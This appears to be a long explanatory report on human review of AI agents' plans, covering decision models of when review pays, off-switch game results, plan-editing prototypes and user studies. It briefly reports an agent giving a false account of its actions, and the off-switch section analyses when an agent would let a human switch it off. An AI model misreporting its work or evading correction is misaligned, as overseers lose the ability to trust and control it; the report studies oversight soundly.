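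Review has the most to offer when running the plan and dropping it look equally good, which happens at p = 0.625. Both are then worth 0.625. Review is worth 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.8d × 0.375, or 0.5625 + 0.3d, which is more than 0.625 only if d is above about 0.21. A reviewer with a lower catch rate than that never makes review the best option, whatever the value of p. Higher catch rates give these ranges:

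| Share of unwanted plans caught (d) | Chance that the plan is wanted (p) at which review is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.286 to 0.889 |
| 75% | 0.444 to 0.857 |
| 50% | 0.545 to 0.800 |
| 25% | 0.615 to 0.667 |
| 20% | None |

Reviewers may not reach a catch rate of 21%. Researchers have measured rates of 13.6% and about 5% among people approving an agent's individual commands rather than whole plans. As reviewers get worse, the range in which asking is the best choice also shrinks from both ends, because an agent with a doubtful plan does better to drop it and an agent with a fairly good plan does better to run it.

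The figure of 0.21 depends on the utilities, which suit an assistant whose worst mistake is a nuisance. On a scale from zero to one, the worst outcome scores zero however bad it is. If that outcome is a disaster, all the ordinary ones score close to one, and small differences between them become hard to judge. Open-ended units are easier to work with when the stakes are high.

### When a wrong run is expensive

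Let q be the chance that the plan is right, B the benefit of running a right plan, and L the loss from running a wrong one. Running the plan unreviewed is worth

qB − (1 − q)L

Review changes this in three ways. The reviewer stops a share d of wrong plans, spoils a share f of right ones by rejecting them or editing them badly, and spends time worth c. Review is therefore worth

q(1 − f)B − (1 − q)(1 − d)L − c

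Subtracting one from the other shows that review beats running unreviewed when

(1 − q)dL > qfB + c

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what the review costs.

As another example, suppose that 95% of the invoice agent's plans are right and that a right plan is worth 1. Suppose also that the manager spoils 2% of right plans and that her time on each plan is worth 0.05. The right side is then 0.95 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.05, or 0.069. If a wrong run loses 20, the left side is 0.05 × 20 × d, or d, so she needs to catch only 6.9% of wrong plans. If a wrong run loses 200, she needs to catch only 0.7%. On this comparison, even a very poor reviewer is worth having when a wrong run loses a lot.

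That conclusion is too optimistic because it leaves out the option of not running the plan, which is worth 0. Running the plan unreviewed is worth −0.05 with a loss of 20 and −9.05 with a loss of 200, so not running it is better in both cases. Review has to beat the better of these two alternatives, and the table gives the catch rate needed to beat each one.

| Loss from a wrong run (L) | Value of running unreviewed | Catch rate needed to beat running unreviewed | Catch rate needed to beat not running |
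|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Impossible | Any |
| 5 | 0.70 | 27.6% | Any |
| 20 | −0.05 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 200 | −9.05 | 0.7% | 91.2% |

When the loss is 1, review isn't worth the time even if the reviewer is perfect. When it is 20, a modest catch rate is enough to make review worthwhile. When it is 200, the manager has to catch more than 90% of wrong plans, or the firm would do better to send no reminders that month.

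The 0.7% figure is misleading in another way. A manager who rejected one plan in fifty at random, without reading any of them, would stop 2% of wrong plans and 2% of right ones. With a loss of 200, she would pass the test easily, even with the full charge for her time. Her rejections help only because running these plans does more harm than good on average, so cancelling any of them at random is an improvement.

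Review becomes harder to justify as agents improve. If 99% of plans are right and a wrong run loses 20, running plans without review is worth 0.79 on average, and the manager must catch about 35% of the wrong plans to do better. She would also see only one wrong plan in a hundred, which is unlikely to keep her alert.

The firm can also change the other quantities. If the agent sends three reminders and waits a day before sending the rest, a wrong plan does less damage. A preview or a set of drafts should raise d, though it may also raise c. These measures follow Horvitz's advice to limit the harm from mistakes, and they matter most when the firm can't count on the reviewer to catch nine errors in ten.

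### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same three options to find out when a robot that serves a human has an incentive to let the human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the switch. Only the human knows how good the action would be.

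Call the action's value to the human U, and let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of that value. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first term is what the robot can expect if it waits. The second is the better of acting and switching off. If the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The human's decision is then free information.

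The result weakens when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the child can't tell whether it is driving badly. For the case in which the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

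Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile only if the human's choices depend strongly enough on how good the action is.

If a manager approves every plan, good or bad, π′ is zero. When the plans are good on average, she never overrules the agent, so Δ is zero and her review only takes time. When the plans are bad on average, waiting for her approval is worse than cancelling them, because she lets all of them through.

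In this model the human mostly errs when little is at stake. A real reviewer may miss an important error as easily as a minor one if it isn't on the screen. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes this restriction by letting the error rates for good and bad actions each take any value. In the notation above, its proof gives waiting a value of q(1 − f)B − (1 − q)(1 − d)L, which is the formula for plan review without the term for the reviewer's time.

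A person may also decline to look. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the original game is a special case in which asking always leads the human to oversee. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns separate costs to asking and overseeing. If the agent asks and the person trusts it without overseeing, the result is the same as if it had never asked, minus the cost of asking. The same is true when a person presses Run without reading the plan.

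The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. The wrong code crashes the computer on version 1.0, for a payoff of −5, but merely fails on version 2.0, for a payoff of −1. The right code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0.

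If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code at once and waits for permission only with the new code, which could crash the computer. Even a perfectly rational user is a poor judge of a proposal when they don't have the fact that decides whether it is a good one.

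Garber and colleagues also prove that the human can safely have the final say if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. That supports showing the customers and their disputes on the plan screen. But the proofs assume that the human is rational and can review information without effort, and neither assumption holds for a manager reading four thousand rows. They also found that an assistant with a limited ability to communicate can defer less often than one that can't communicate.

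A supervisor's fallibility is not enough reason for an agent to escape supervision, because the agent may also misjudge its own reliability. For example, an invoice agent that puts its chance of being right at 99% when the true figure is 95% would skip reviews that the firm needs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues caution that an overconfident agent is hard to correct, while an underconfident one gets little done. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a related proof that, with an imperfect human, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

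### From guessing goals to checking behaviour

In 2007 Horvitz thought research on mixed initiative was still at an early stage. He had become interested in grounding, which is how people working together establish that they understand each other. He imagined an assistant with a light that glowed green when understanding was good, yellow when there was some confusion, and red when the joint work was probably failing. He also proposed software to monitor conversations between pilots and air-traffic controllers for dangerous misunderstandings, citing the 1977 collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people.

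A coloured light would help only with doubts that the assistant can detect. If an invoice agent confidently misread "unpaid", the light would be green, and the manager would have one more reason to approve the plan.

Verification became an explicit topic in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), which Horvitz co-wrote. One of the twelve problems it lists is how an agent should help the user verify its behaviour. Users need a way to check what the agent understood because it can misunderstand or ignore even clearly stated goals. In one example, a coding agent plans a repair but leaves out updating the tests. This is a missing step, like the absent bank check, and nothing in the 1999 principles would prompt a user to look for it.

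Bansal and colleagues want agents to get permission before taking actions that are expensive, irreversible or likely to go against the user's preferences. They suggest plan approval as one way to do this and cite a GitHub coding tool that already had it. In their example, an agent deletes old files to save space, including project documents the user had meant to look through first.

They are also wary of telling people too much. In another example, an agent that manages social media accounts sends its user dozens of updates a day. In one update, the agent reports that it has moved a post to a new time, which coincides with a sensitive industry event. The user overlooks the update, and the post causes a backlash, even though the agent had disclosed the change in advance and the user could have stopped it.

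One remedy they propose is to give more detail about the steps that would surprise the user and less about the steps the user expects. For the invoice plan, that would mean putting the disputed bills at the top of the screen. To do so, the agent would have to know that the manager doesn't expect those bills in the plan.

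## Prototypes that turn an agent's plan into something editable

Software has to turn the manager's request into fields on her screen. The language model is first asked to write a plan that fits a schema, a fixed list of the fields a plan may contain and the kind of value each can hold. The invoice agent's schema might include a status, a date, a text and a send setting. A program rejects the plan if it doesn't fit the schema. Otherwise it draws a widget for each field according to its type, such as a date picker for the date and a menu for the status. When the manager changes a value in a widget, the program updates the stored plan. When she presses Run, either a program carries out the stored plan or a model reads it and decides what to do.

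*ECHO* (Fu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a slide editor in which the user clicks on part of a slide and types an instruction, and a model proposes a list of changes from a fixed set of operations. The user confirms the list before a program carries it out. The program copies the file before every change, so undo restores it exactly. Depending on the underlying model, ECHO aimed its changes at the right part of the slide 55% to 85% of the time, so users need to read the list carefully. In a study with 14 people, reported workload fell from 82.6 to 65.4, but workload doesn't measure how many wrong changes they stopped.

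### Failures that show and failures that don't

Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, tested whether the structured plan is needed. They worked on what-if analysis, in which a business user asks, for example, how many customers the company would lose if complaints fell by half. The user gets back a small interface with sliders, menus and a chart to explore.

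They first asked three models to write the interface directly as code, giving each model 150 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no working interface for 17.3% of its questions, GPT-5 for 20.7% and GPT-4o for 44.7%. Those failures were obvious, but between 35.5% and 81.9% of the working interfaces, depending on the model, also got some part of the question wrong. The models most often mistook the objective or the constraints. An automated judge did the scoring and agreed with human scoring on 90% of a sample of 40.

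One question was how far two kinds of advertising would have to rise for sales to pass $950,000, counting only weeks with few views of a third kind. GPT-5 built a complete interface with sliders, summary cards and a heat map, and reported that sales could reach at most $933,027. The target was achievable, but GPT-5's code had trained its sales model without the restriction on weeks and had tested only a few, badly spaced increases. Neither mistake was visible on the screen, so a user could have found them only by reading the code.

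In the second approach, the model wrote a specification with named fields for details such as the data to include, the outcome, the objective and the constraints. A compiler, a program that follows fixed rules, then built the interface from the specification. Three models each wrote specifications for 405 questions, and 52.42% of the 1,215 specifications were right. That figure includes some human help, because the researchers had corrected the models' mistakes about which type of analysis each question called for.

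An explicit specification did not stop the silent failures. Of the 578 wrong specifications, 58 failed to compile. The other 520, or 43% of all the specifications the models wrote, produced a working interface that didn't show what the user had asked for. In one case the user wanted the five most important variables, but the specification had −5 in the corresponding field, so the interface displayed the five least important ones in the same format. A person could still see the −5 in the specification without reading any code.

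### Who did the repair

Researchers and models repaired the faulty specifications together, which reduced the number of wrong ones from 578 to 238 and left 80.42% of all specifications correct. Two researchers compared every specification with an agreed answer and identified the errors. The model that had written a faulty specification then received the name of the error, a short instruction for fixing it and two or three worked examples, and rewrote the specification. The researchers checked the results.

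Models did poorly when Gathani and colleagues gave them the human annotators' task of checking specifications for errors. They correctly judged whether a specification contained any error 64% of the time. A model that marked every specification as error-free would have scored about 56%, since the annotators found errors in 44% of them. The models were even worse at naming the type of error, and they reported errors 3 to 23 times as often as the annotators did.

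This supports human review to a limited extent. Once a person has found an error in a named field, a model can often fix it. But researchers with an answer key found these errors, and nobody tested whether a business user would. Gathani and colleagues call that test the essential next step. Even the two researchers who wrote the answer key initially disagreed about the meaning of 179 of the 405 questions. A real user knows what they meant, which would help the office manager with the cut-off date but not with the disputed bills.

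Repair also created new errors. When a model rewrote a specification to correct one field, it sometimes changed neighbouring fields, for example by replacing a filter with a different kind of restriction. A manager who asks an agent to correct the date should therefore recheck the rest of the plan, in case "save as drafts" has changed back to "send immediately".

### Plans made of steps

A what-if specification has a small, fixed set of fields, but agents that search the web, write code or handle files need plans of varying length. Prototypes for these agents let people edit the steps.

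AMBIPOM, a prototype presented in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), displays the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for one of four specialised agents, and the arrows show which results each subtask needs. The paper classifies edits in three ways. The *mode* is structural if the user changes the graph directly, and semantic if the user types feedback for a model to act on. The *scope* of feedback is global if it concerns the whole plan, and targeted if it concerns selected boxes. The *level* is low for a single change, such as deleting an arrow, and high for a compound one, such as splitting a box in two. To add the missing bank check to an invoice plan, the manager could draw a new box herself, ask for it in a message about the whole plan, or select the box that searches the ledger and ask the model to split it.

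Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory used AMBIPOM and a simpler version that had only global feedback and low-level edits. They had to revise plans that could contain errors and get the right answer to questions such as the average number of chapters in a *Harry Potter* book. They succeeded on 71.2% of tasks with the simpler version and 63.5% with the full one, or 37 and 33 of 52 tasks. The extra tools lowered the mental effort of direct editing from 4.4 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale but saved no time.

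This study comes closer than the other prototype evaluations to measuring how many errors people catch, because a participant who missed a serious fault would usually get a wrong answer. But it doesn't give a catch rate, because a wrong answer could also come from an agent's mistake during the run. Even with the simpler version, plans scored 2.9 out of 3 for containing the essential steps, yet more than a quarter of the answers were wrong. The participants also knew their job was to fix the plan, while an office manager who receives a plan may assume it's fine.

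Participants checked less as the sessions went on. Most began by going through the graph box by box, and many recalculated figures or opened the intermediate results. Later, as they tired, they accepted outputs that looked plausible. They also came to trust the model-assisted edits more. He and colleagues observed this decline without counting the checks, but it occurred among experienced users within sessions of one to three hours.

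They also ran a test without human users, in which a model followed written instructions to revise deliberately damaged plans. For arithmetic problems with a missing step, the answer was right 86% of the time when the model saw and rewrote the whole plan. It was right 13% of the time when the model saw only the selected part, even counting only revisions that fitted back into the plan. Targeted edits left all the other steps unchanged, while full rewrites occasionally changed steps the model hadn't been asked to change. A manager who wants a bank check added can therefore ask for a full rewrite, which is more likely to work, or a targeted edit, which is less likely to change steps she has already reviewed.

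In another test, GPT-5.4 played the user and tried to repair plans that a weak model had got wrong on its own. It fixed 61.5% of the arithmetic plans with global feedback and none with targeted feedback. Better planners produce fewer plans that need repair, as GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans out of 200, plus 16 that the software couldn't read, while GPT-5-mini wrote 5 faulty ones.

### Editing during the run

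Cocoa, a research assistant by Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), lets users go back and forth between planning and execution. The plan appears as a list in the user's project document, where they can reword, add or delete steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. They can run the steps one at a time and correct a result before the next step uses it, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a search and adding ones the agent missed. They can then change the rest of the plan.

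Each result gives the reviewer evidence about whether the plan is working, which the plan alone can't provide. An invoice agent built this way could stop after searching the ledger and show the manager the forty names. She could then remove the disputed bills from the list before the agent wrote any emails.

Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and a chat window connected to the same agent to work on open questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat. The two systems did not differ significantly in ease of use or general usefulness. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed (32.6%), reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted 4.

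These figures don't show how many errors participants caught. Each step produced an average of 12.9 items, such as papers or topics, and participants deleted 2.1 of them. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was reasonably precise, but participants could also have deleted so few because they overlooked irrelevant papers. Participants spent 33.6% of the session inspecting the agent's output when using Cocoa, compared with 54.1% when using the chat. They spent more time editing with Cocoa, which may mean that they checked the output as they edited, or that they steered the agent more and checked its output less.

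In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa on their own research for a week and kept more of the work for themselves, especially close reading, running experiments and judging what was new about an idea. One participant often took the last step because it concerned the main innovation, and said they didn't trust the agent with it. Assigning a step to a person is a stronger safeguard than asking them to approve the agent's version, because they have to do the work. The bookkeeper could take the bank check, and the agent would wait until it was done.

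### A plan editor for a web agent

Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype from Microsoft, is closest to the invoice agent because it acts on live websites. Its plans are numbered instructions in ordinary language. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025, *Magentic-UI*) considered using a computer program as the plan, which would have been more flexible, but decided that people would find it harder to understand. Users can edit the steps, ask for changes in a message or have the agent start again, and nothing runs until they accept the plan. During the run, they can pause the agent or take over its browser.

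Users can edit the plan to add what they know. If the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, for example, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells it can correct that step. Mozannar and colleagues also hope that planning together will let people watch the run less closely. That would be risky with agents that depart from their plans as often as the ones Oota and colleagues tested.

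Magentic-UI has a second safeguard, the action guard, for steps that might be irreversible. Developers label each type of action in advance, so the agent always asks for approval before uploading a file and never before scrolling a page. Clicking a button is only sometimes irreversible, so a language model decides whether the user needs to approve it. Sending a reminder from a webmail page is a button click, so the model decides whether the manager gets to approve it.

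The researchers removed the user and switched off approvals for the published benchmarks, so the scores don't measure whether any of this improves oversight. With GPT-4o, for example, Magentic-UI completed 72.2% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on live websites. Mozannar and colleagues also ran tests with simulated users, qualitative studies with real ones, and safety tests. Simulated users can help test whether an agent makes good use of help, but not whether a busy person would read the plan.

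After a run ends, users can check the result by reviewing the agent's actions or asking the agent questions. The recorded actions are better evidence, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had given a false account of what it had done.

### Turning phrases into controls

The prototypes so far let people edit fields or steps. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Malleable Prompting, which turns words in a request into controls. In "write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", "funny" becomes a slider and "3 paragraphs" becomes a number with buttons to raise or lower it. Users can also select any other phrase and choose a widget for it.

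The sliders work on the probabilities from which a model picks each word. The software calculates how likely a word is with the phrase in the request and without it, and the slider sets how much of the difference to apply:

log p(λ) = log p(without) + λ × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

Here λ is the position of the slider, from 0 to 3. At 0 the phrase has no effect, and at 1 it has its ordinary effect. Suppose the office manager puts "firm" on a slider, and setting it to 1 raises the probability of "immediately" at some point in the reminder from 1% to 4%. With λ at 2, the software multiplies the original 1% by 4 twice, which gives 16% before it adjusts all the probabilities to add up to 100%. On a seven-point scale, moving a slider up by one point raised the strength of a quality by 0.61 points on average, as judged by another language model. Writing the number into the request instead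 raised it by 0.32.

Twelve people used the widgets and an ordinary chat to reproduce target texts, such as an email to a manager in a formal tone. On average, they matched 3.61 of 4 required features with the widgets and 3.31 with the chat. Their sense of control differed much more, at 6.25 out of 7 with the widgets and 4.08 with the chat. The study tested steering, since participants could see the text they were trying to reproduce and none of the texts contained an error for them to find.

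Sliders accounted for 86% of the adjustments people made, and participants used them mainly for tone. They rarely changed menus and numbers after setting them up. That is sensible for a blog post, but in an invoice plan the menu and the date determine who receives an email. A manager with similar habits would give most of her attention to the wording rather than to who receives it.

### Where the edited value goes

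An edit is enforced if a program applies the new value exactly, and reinterpreted if a model takes the value as input and the model's output determines the effect. The prototypes handle edits both ways, sometimes on the same screen.

| What the user changes | What the software does with it |
|---|---|
| A field in a what-if specification | A program repeats the analysis with the new value |
| A box or arrow in AMBIPOM | A program changes the graph exactly, and a model then carries out the task written in each box |
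| Typed feedback in AMBIPOM | A model rewrites the plan or the selected part |
| The wording of a step in Cocoa | A model follows the new wording, and may replace later steps that no longer fit |
| A step in Magentic-UI | A model writes an updated plan for approval, then interprets each step as it runs |
| A slider or on/off switch in Malleable Prompting | A program changes the probabilities of words |
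| A menu or number in Malleable Prompting | A program puts the new words into the request, and a model reads it |

A widget's appearance doesn't reliably show how it works. In Malleable Prompting, a number is only text for the model to follow, even though it looks more exact than a slider for "funny". AMBIPOM's direct edits make exact changes to the graph, but if the manager typed a new date into a box's text, a model would still have to interpret it.

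Suppose the manager changes the cut-off date from 1 December to 1 November. If the plan is enforced, a program puts the new date into its search of the ledger:

status = "unpaid" and due date < 1 November

An invoice due on 10 November doesn't match, so its owner isn't on the list of people to email. The model can still write a poor reminder, but it can't affect who gets one.

If the plan is reinterpreted, the model receives a sentence such as "Remind customers whose unpaid invoices were due before 1 November", perhaps with the manager's original request to chase unpaid invoices, and has to write the search itself. A good model will usually do this correctly, but it could use the date of issue instead of the due date, or give more weight to the original request and include everyone who hasn't paid. The manager would see the same date picker, set to 1 November, whether the plan was enforced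 or reinterpreted. The firm can test for this by setting the date to before its first invoice and previewing the result. An enforced plan will select nobody, so if any customers appear, the plan is being reinterpreted. An empty preview doesn't prove that the plan is enforced, because a model reinterpreting it may also select nobody.

Enforcing a value doesn't help when the value is wrong. The program will select every customer marked "unpaid", including those who dispute their bills. A model that read the ledger as it worked might detect a dispute and withhold the reminder. The what-if compiler has the same weakness, as the −5 example shows.

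A designer can combine the two methods by letting the model choose its actions within limits that a program enforces. Magentic-UI does this for websites. The user can list the sites the agent may visit, and the agent needs explicit permission to visit any other site, even if it is in the plan. Similarly, once the manager had approved a list of customers, an invoice agent's mail tool could block email to anyone else, while the model could still skip a customer whose account showed a dispute. This is probably the best arrangement for a manager who wants her edits to count as oversight, because the agent can be more cautious than the plan but can't exceed it.

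### What the fields leave out

Even a perfectly enforced plan protects only what it has fields for, and its designers chose those fields before the manager saw them. In the what-if study, the researchers' specification language at first couldn't express a phrase such as "customers with higher estimated salary", which needs a calculation to decide who counts, so they had to extend the language and generate specifications again. An office manager can't extend the schema her plan uses. If it has no field for exclusions, she can only mention the disputed bills in a message, provided she remembers them, and hope the model acts on it.

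In Malleable Prompting, a model first picks out phrases that look adjustable. It can also suggest further preferences, which all twelve participants valued. Five of them still typed in qualities that the widgets didn't cover. But people can only type preferences they have thought of, and the model can't make a widget from a fact that is missing from the request. For example, "Chase unpaid invoices" doesn't mention bank payments.

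Plans made of steps are more open, since people can add whatever they like. A manager could add the bank check to a list like Cocoa's, though she might be less likely to think of it when the plan looks complete.

A well-chosen field can help a reviewer notice what a plan leaves out. In the what-if study, models that wrote code directly went wrong most often on objectives and constraints, which they didn't have to state. A specification has a field for each, so a reviewer can see when one is empty. This works better if the field is compulsory. The field for restricting an analysis to part of the data was optional, and in one case a model omitted it even though the question concerned only transactional emails. The resulting interface covered every email and didn't show that a restriction was missing. If the field had been compulsory and the model had entered "all emails", the user could have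 seen the mistake and corrected it.

The invoice plan could include the lines "Exclude: nobody" and "Bank payments entered up to: 27 November". Neither needs a better model or a more elaborate widget. The first could remind the manager of customers who dispute their bills, and the second shows her that five days of payments are missing. But the designer has to know how the firm keeps its books, or ask the bookkeeper, before deciding what to show.

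## Experiments in which people review and edit an LLM's plan

A line like "Exclude: nobody" protects the customers with disputed bills only if the manager reads it and realises it is wrong. Three studies gave people plans from a large language model (LLM) that contained known faults. The results give some idea of how many faults people find and how often they damage a plan without any.

### Editing plans for everyday errands

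*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person worked with an AI assistant on six tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights, in a simulation that used no real money. One group could edit the assistant's plans, one could supervise its actions during the run, one could do both, and one could do neither. Supervisors saw each proposed action and could let it proceed, send feedback or choose a different action.

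The plans were numbered outlines, and the assistant turned each main step into exactly one action. People learned this rule in a tutorial and could click a button to see every action the assistant could take. They could reword, add or delete steps, or split one step into two.

Three of the six plans were flawed. In the first, the user wanted two currency trades, but the plan put both into one step, so the assistant would make only one. In the second, the user gave the last five digits of a credit card, but the plan had no step for looking up the full number. The third plan, for booking a television repair, ended with an extra step that matched none of the available actions. In the researchers' sample run, this step led the assistant to submit the repair request again.

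He and colleagues graded every plan from 1 to 5 after any editing. A plan scored 1 if it didn't cover what the user had asked for, and 2 if it covered everything but broke the format, as the currency plan did. It scored 3 if a step would lead to the wrong kind of action, 4 if a detail was missing or wrong, and 5 if it was complete. They counted a run as successful if it produced the right result, even if the assistant also took a harmless but unnecessary action, such as an extra flight search.

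| Errand | Fault in the plan | Plan quality: fixed → editable | Success with no human input | Success with editing only | Success with supervision only | Success with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | Two trades in one step | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | No card look-up | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | Surplus last step | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
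| Alarms | None | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | None | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 3.8 → 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations behind current models, so its success rates are out of date. The findings about what people did with its plans will stay relevant longer.

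Of the 121 people who could change plans, 104 changed at least one. Together they pressed the delete button 394 times, add 183 times and split 126 times, almost one press for every plan they saw, not counting changes to the wording. Yet the plans got slightly worse on average. All three perfect plans lost quality, and only the currency plan clearly improved.

The currency errand comes closest to measuring how often reviewers catch a fault in the plan. Nobody could succeed without repairing the plan, because the assistant otherwise had no way to make the second trade. About 10% of the people who could only edit the plan succeeded, as did 13% of those who could also supervise. Some people may have repaired the plan but failed because the assistant made a mistake; it failed in about a third of all runs that started from a perfect plan. Allowing for that, probably 10% to 20% of reviewers fixed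 the fault.

This fault came partly from the system's own rules. "Conduct foreign exchange transactions" is a good step in ordinary English, and a reader has to remember the one-action rule to see the fault. The office manager has a similar problem if she doesn't know how the agent will interpret "unpaid".

### Trusting good and bad plans alike

Before each run, participants were asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and answered yes or no. He et al. called an answer calibrated if it was yes for a plan that scored 5, or no for a plan that scored less. Between 75% and 97% of answers were calibrated on the errands with sound plans, depending on the errand and the group, but only 3% to 27% were on the errands with flawed plans.

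People seem to have said yes to nearly every plan, which is a simpler explanation of these figures than that they were good at recognising sound plans and bad at recognising flawed ones. In the two groups that couldn't edit, everyone judged the same six plans, so we can tell from the calibration scores how many people said yes to each. On average, 87% trusted the sound plans and the same share trusted the flawed ones. Someone who answered yes every time would have scored 50% overall, and all four groups scored 50% or 51%.

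The measure has a weakness, because a plan's grade was a poor predictor of whether the task would succeed. The measure counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan was missing a step, but the errand succeeded 78% of the time without human input. It counted trust in the plan for the trip to Japan as good judgment because that plan was perfect, but the plan led to the right result only 6% of the time. The assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request.

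People judged better once they had something concrete to look at. In the currency errand, only 11% of the group with no control and 20% of the group that could only supervise distrusted the plan before the run. The assistant made only one of the two trades in every run by these two groups, and afterwards 48% and 44% distrusted the result. About half still accepted the incomplete job, but many more people noticed the missing trade in the result than in the plan, which is a reason to show the office manager forty draft emails as well as a filter.

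Supervision helped most with the trip to Japan, where it raised success from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan and from 3% to 22% among people who could. The mistake happened during the run, so correcting the plan couldn't have prevented it. More than three-quarters of the supervisors still ended up with a wrong trip, even though they could have compared the itinerary with the request before letting the assistant continue.

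People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. They didn't become better at telling good plans from bad. One participant found planning so hard that they mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine", although a couple turned out to need changes. That participant wanted to go back and forth between planning and testing, much as Cocoa allows. Others asked for an undo button, which Shneiderman had considered essential in 1983.

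### When editing does more harm than good

The decision rule for plan review included both the share of wrong plans that a reviewer stops (d) and the share of right plans that she spoils (f). The invoice example assumed that the manager would spoil only 2% of right plans, but the experiment suggests that this share can be much higher.

Among people who didn't supervise the run, the alarm and flight errands succeeded 96.5% of the time on average when nobody could edit the plan, and 83.5% when people could. Editing therefore turned about 13% of successful runs into failures. For the same group, d was about 10% on the currency errand, if we count only repairs that led to success.

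Reviewers who spoil more right plans than they stop wrong ones are never worth consulting. Review has most to offer when running the plan unreviewed and not running it are worth the same. The expected gain from right plans, qB, then equals the expected loss from wrong ones, (1 − q)L, and the value of review simplifies to

qB(d − f) − c

If f is larger than d, this is negative even when c, the reviewer's time, is zero, and one of the other two options is always better.

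The people who both edited the plan and supervised the run did better. Editing reduced their average success on the alarm and flight errands only from 90% to 86%, so f was about 4%, while d was about 13%. Supervising the run may have let them repair some of the damage they had done to the plan. All these estimates are rough. The two values of d are based on about six and eight people who succeeded, and of the two drops in success, only the one for alarms was statistically reliable. The formula also treats a repaired plan as if the reviewer had only cancelled it, which slightly undervalues a good editor.

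Editing would probably do less harm with a current model than it did with GPT-3.5. A current model might correctly follow a clumsy edit that GPT-3.5 mishandled, and might make both trades when a user asks for two. On the other hand, He and colleagues excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, which made the remaining editors look slightly better than the full group.

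An invoice agent can limit the damage by showing what each edit does, for example by displaying the expected action beside each step of the plan, as He and colleagues suggest. With that display, someone reading the currency plan would have seen one purchase instead of the two trades it needed, and someone who deleted a necessary step from the alarm plan would have seen an action disappear.

### Questions that make a reviewer stop and think

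If people approve plans because the plans look fine, an interface could make them think about a specific question before they continue. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people who might otherwise act on a first impression. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such interruptions reduced overreliance on AI recommendations, but that people disliked the most effective ones.

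Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on AI plans with 214 people from Prolific. They worked through five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan and a finished draft based on it, both produced by GPT-4o before the study. They rated how ready the work was, answered any forcing questions, rated it again and wrote feedback for the AI. They couldn't edit the plan, and they reviewed it only after the AI had carried it out.

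Three of the plans contained a planted fault, which carried over into the draft. The plan for the product reviews had an incorrect step, the one for the minutes lacked an essential step, and the one for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. The other two plans were sound. The faults were meant to resemble mistakes an AI might make by misreading the task. Each type appeared in only one task, so we can't tell from the study which type is hardest to find.

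The participants were divided among four conditions:

- *Assumptions* (45 people): the participant picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in order to include it. They could choose from a few suggested answers or write their own.
- *What-if* (50 people): the participant chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- *Both* (59 people): the participant answered the assumptions question and then the what-if questions.
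- *No question* (60 people): the participant only pressed a button marked Proceed.

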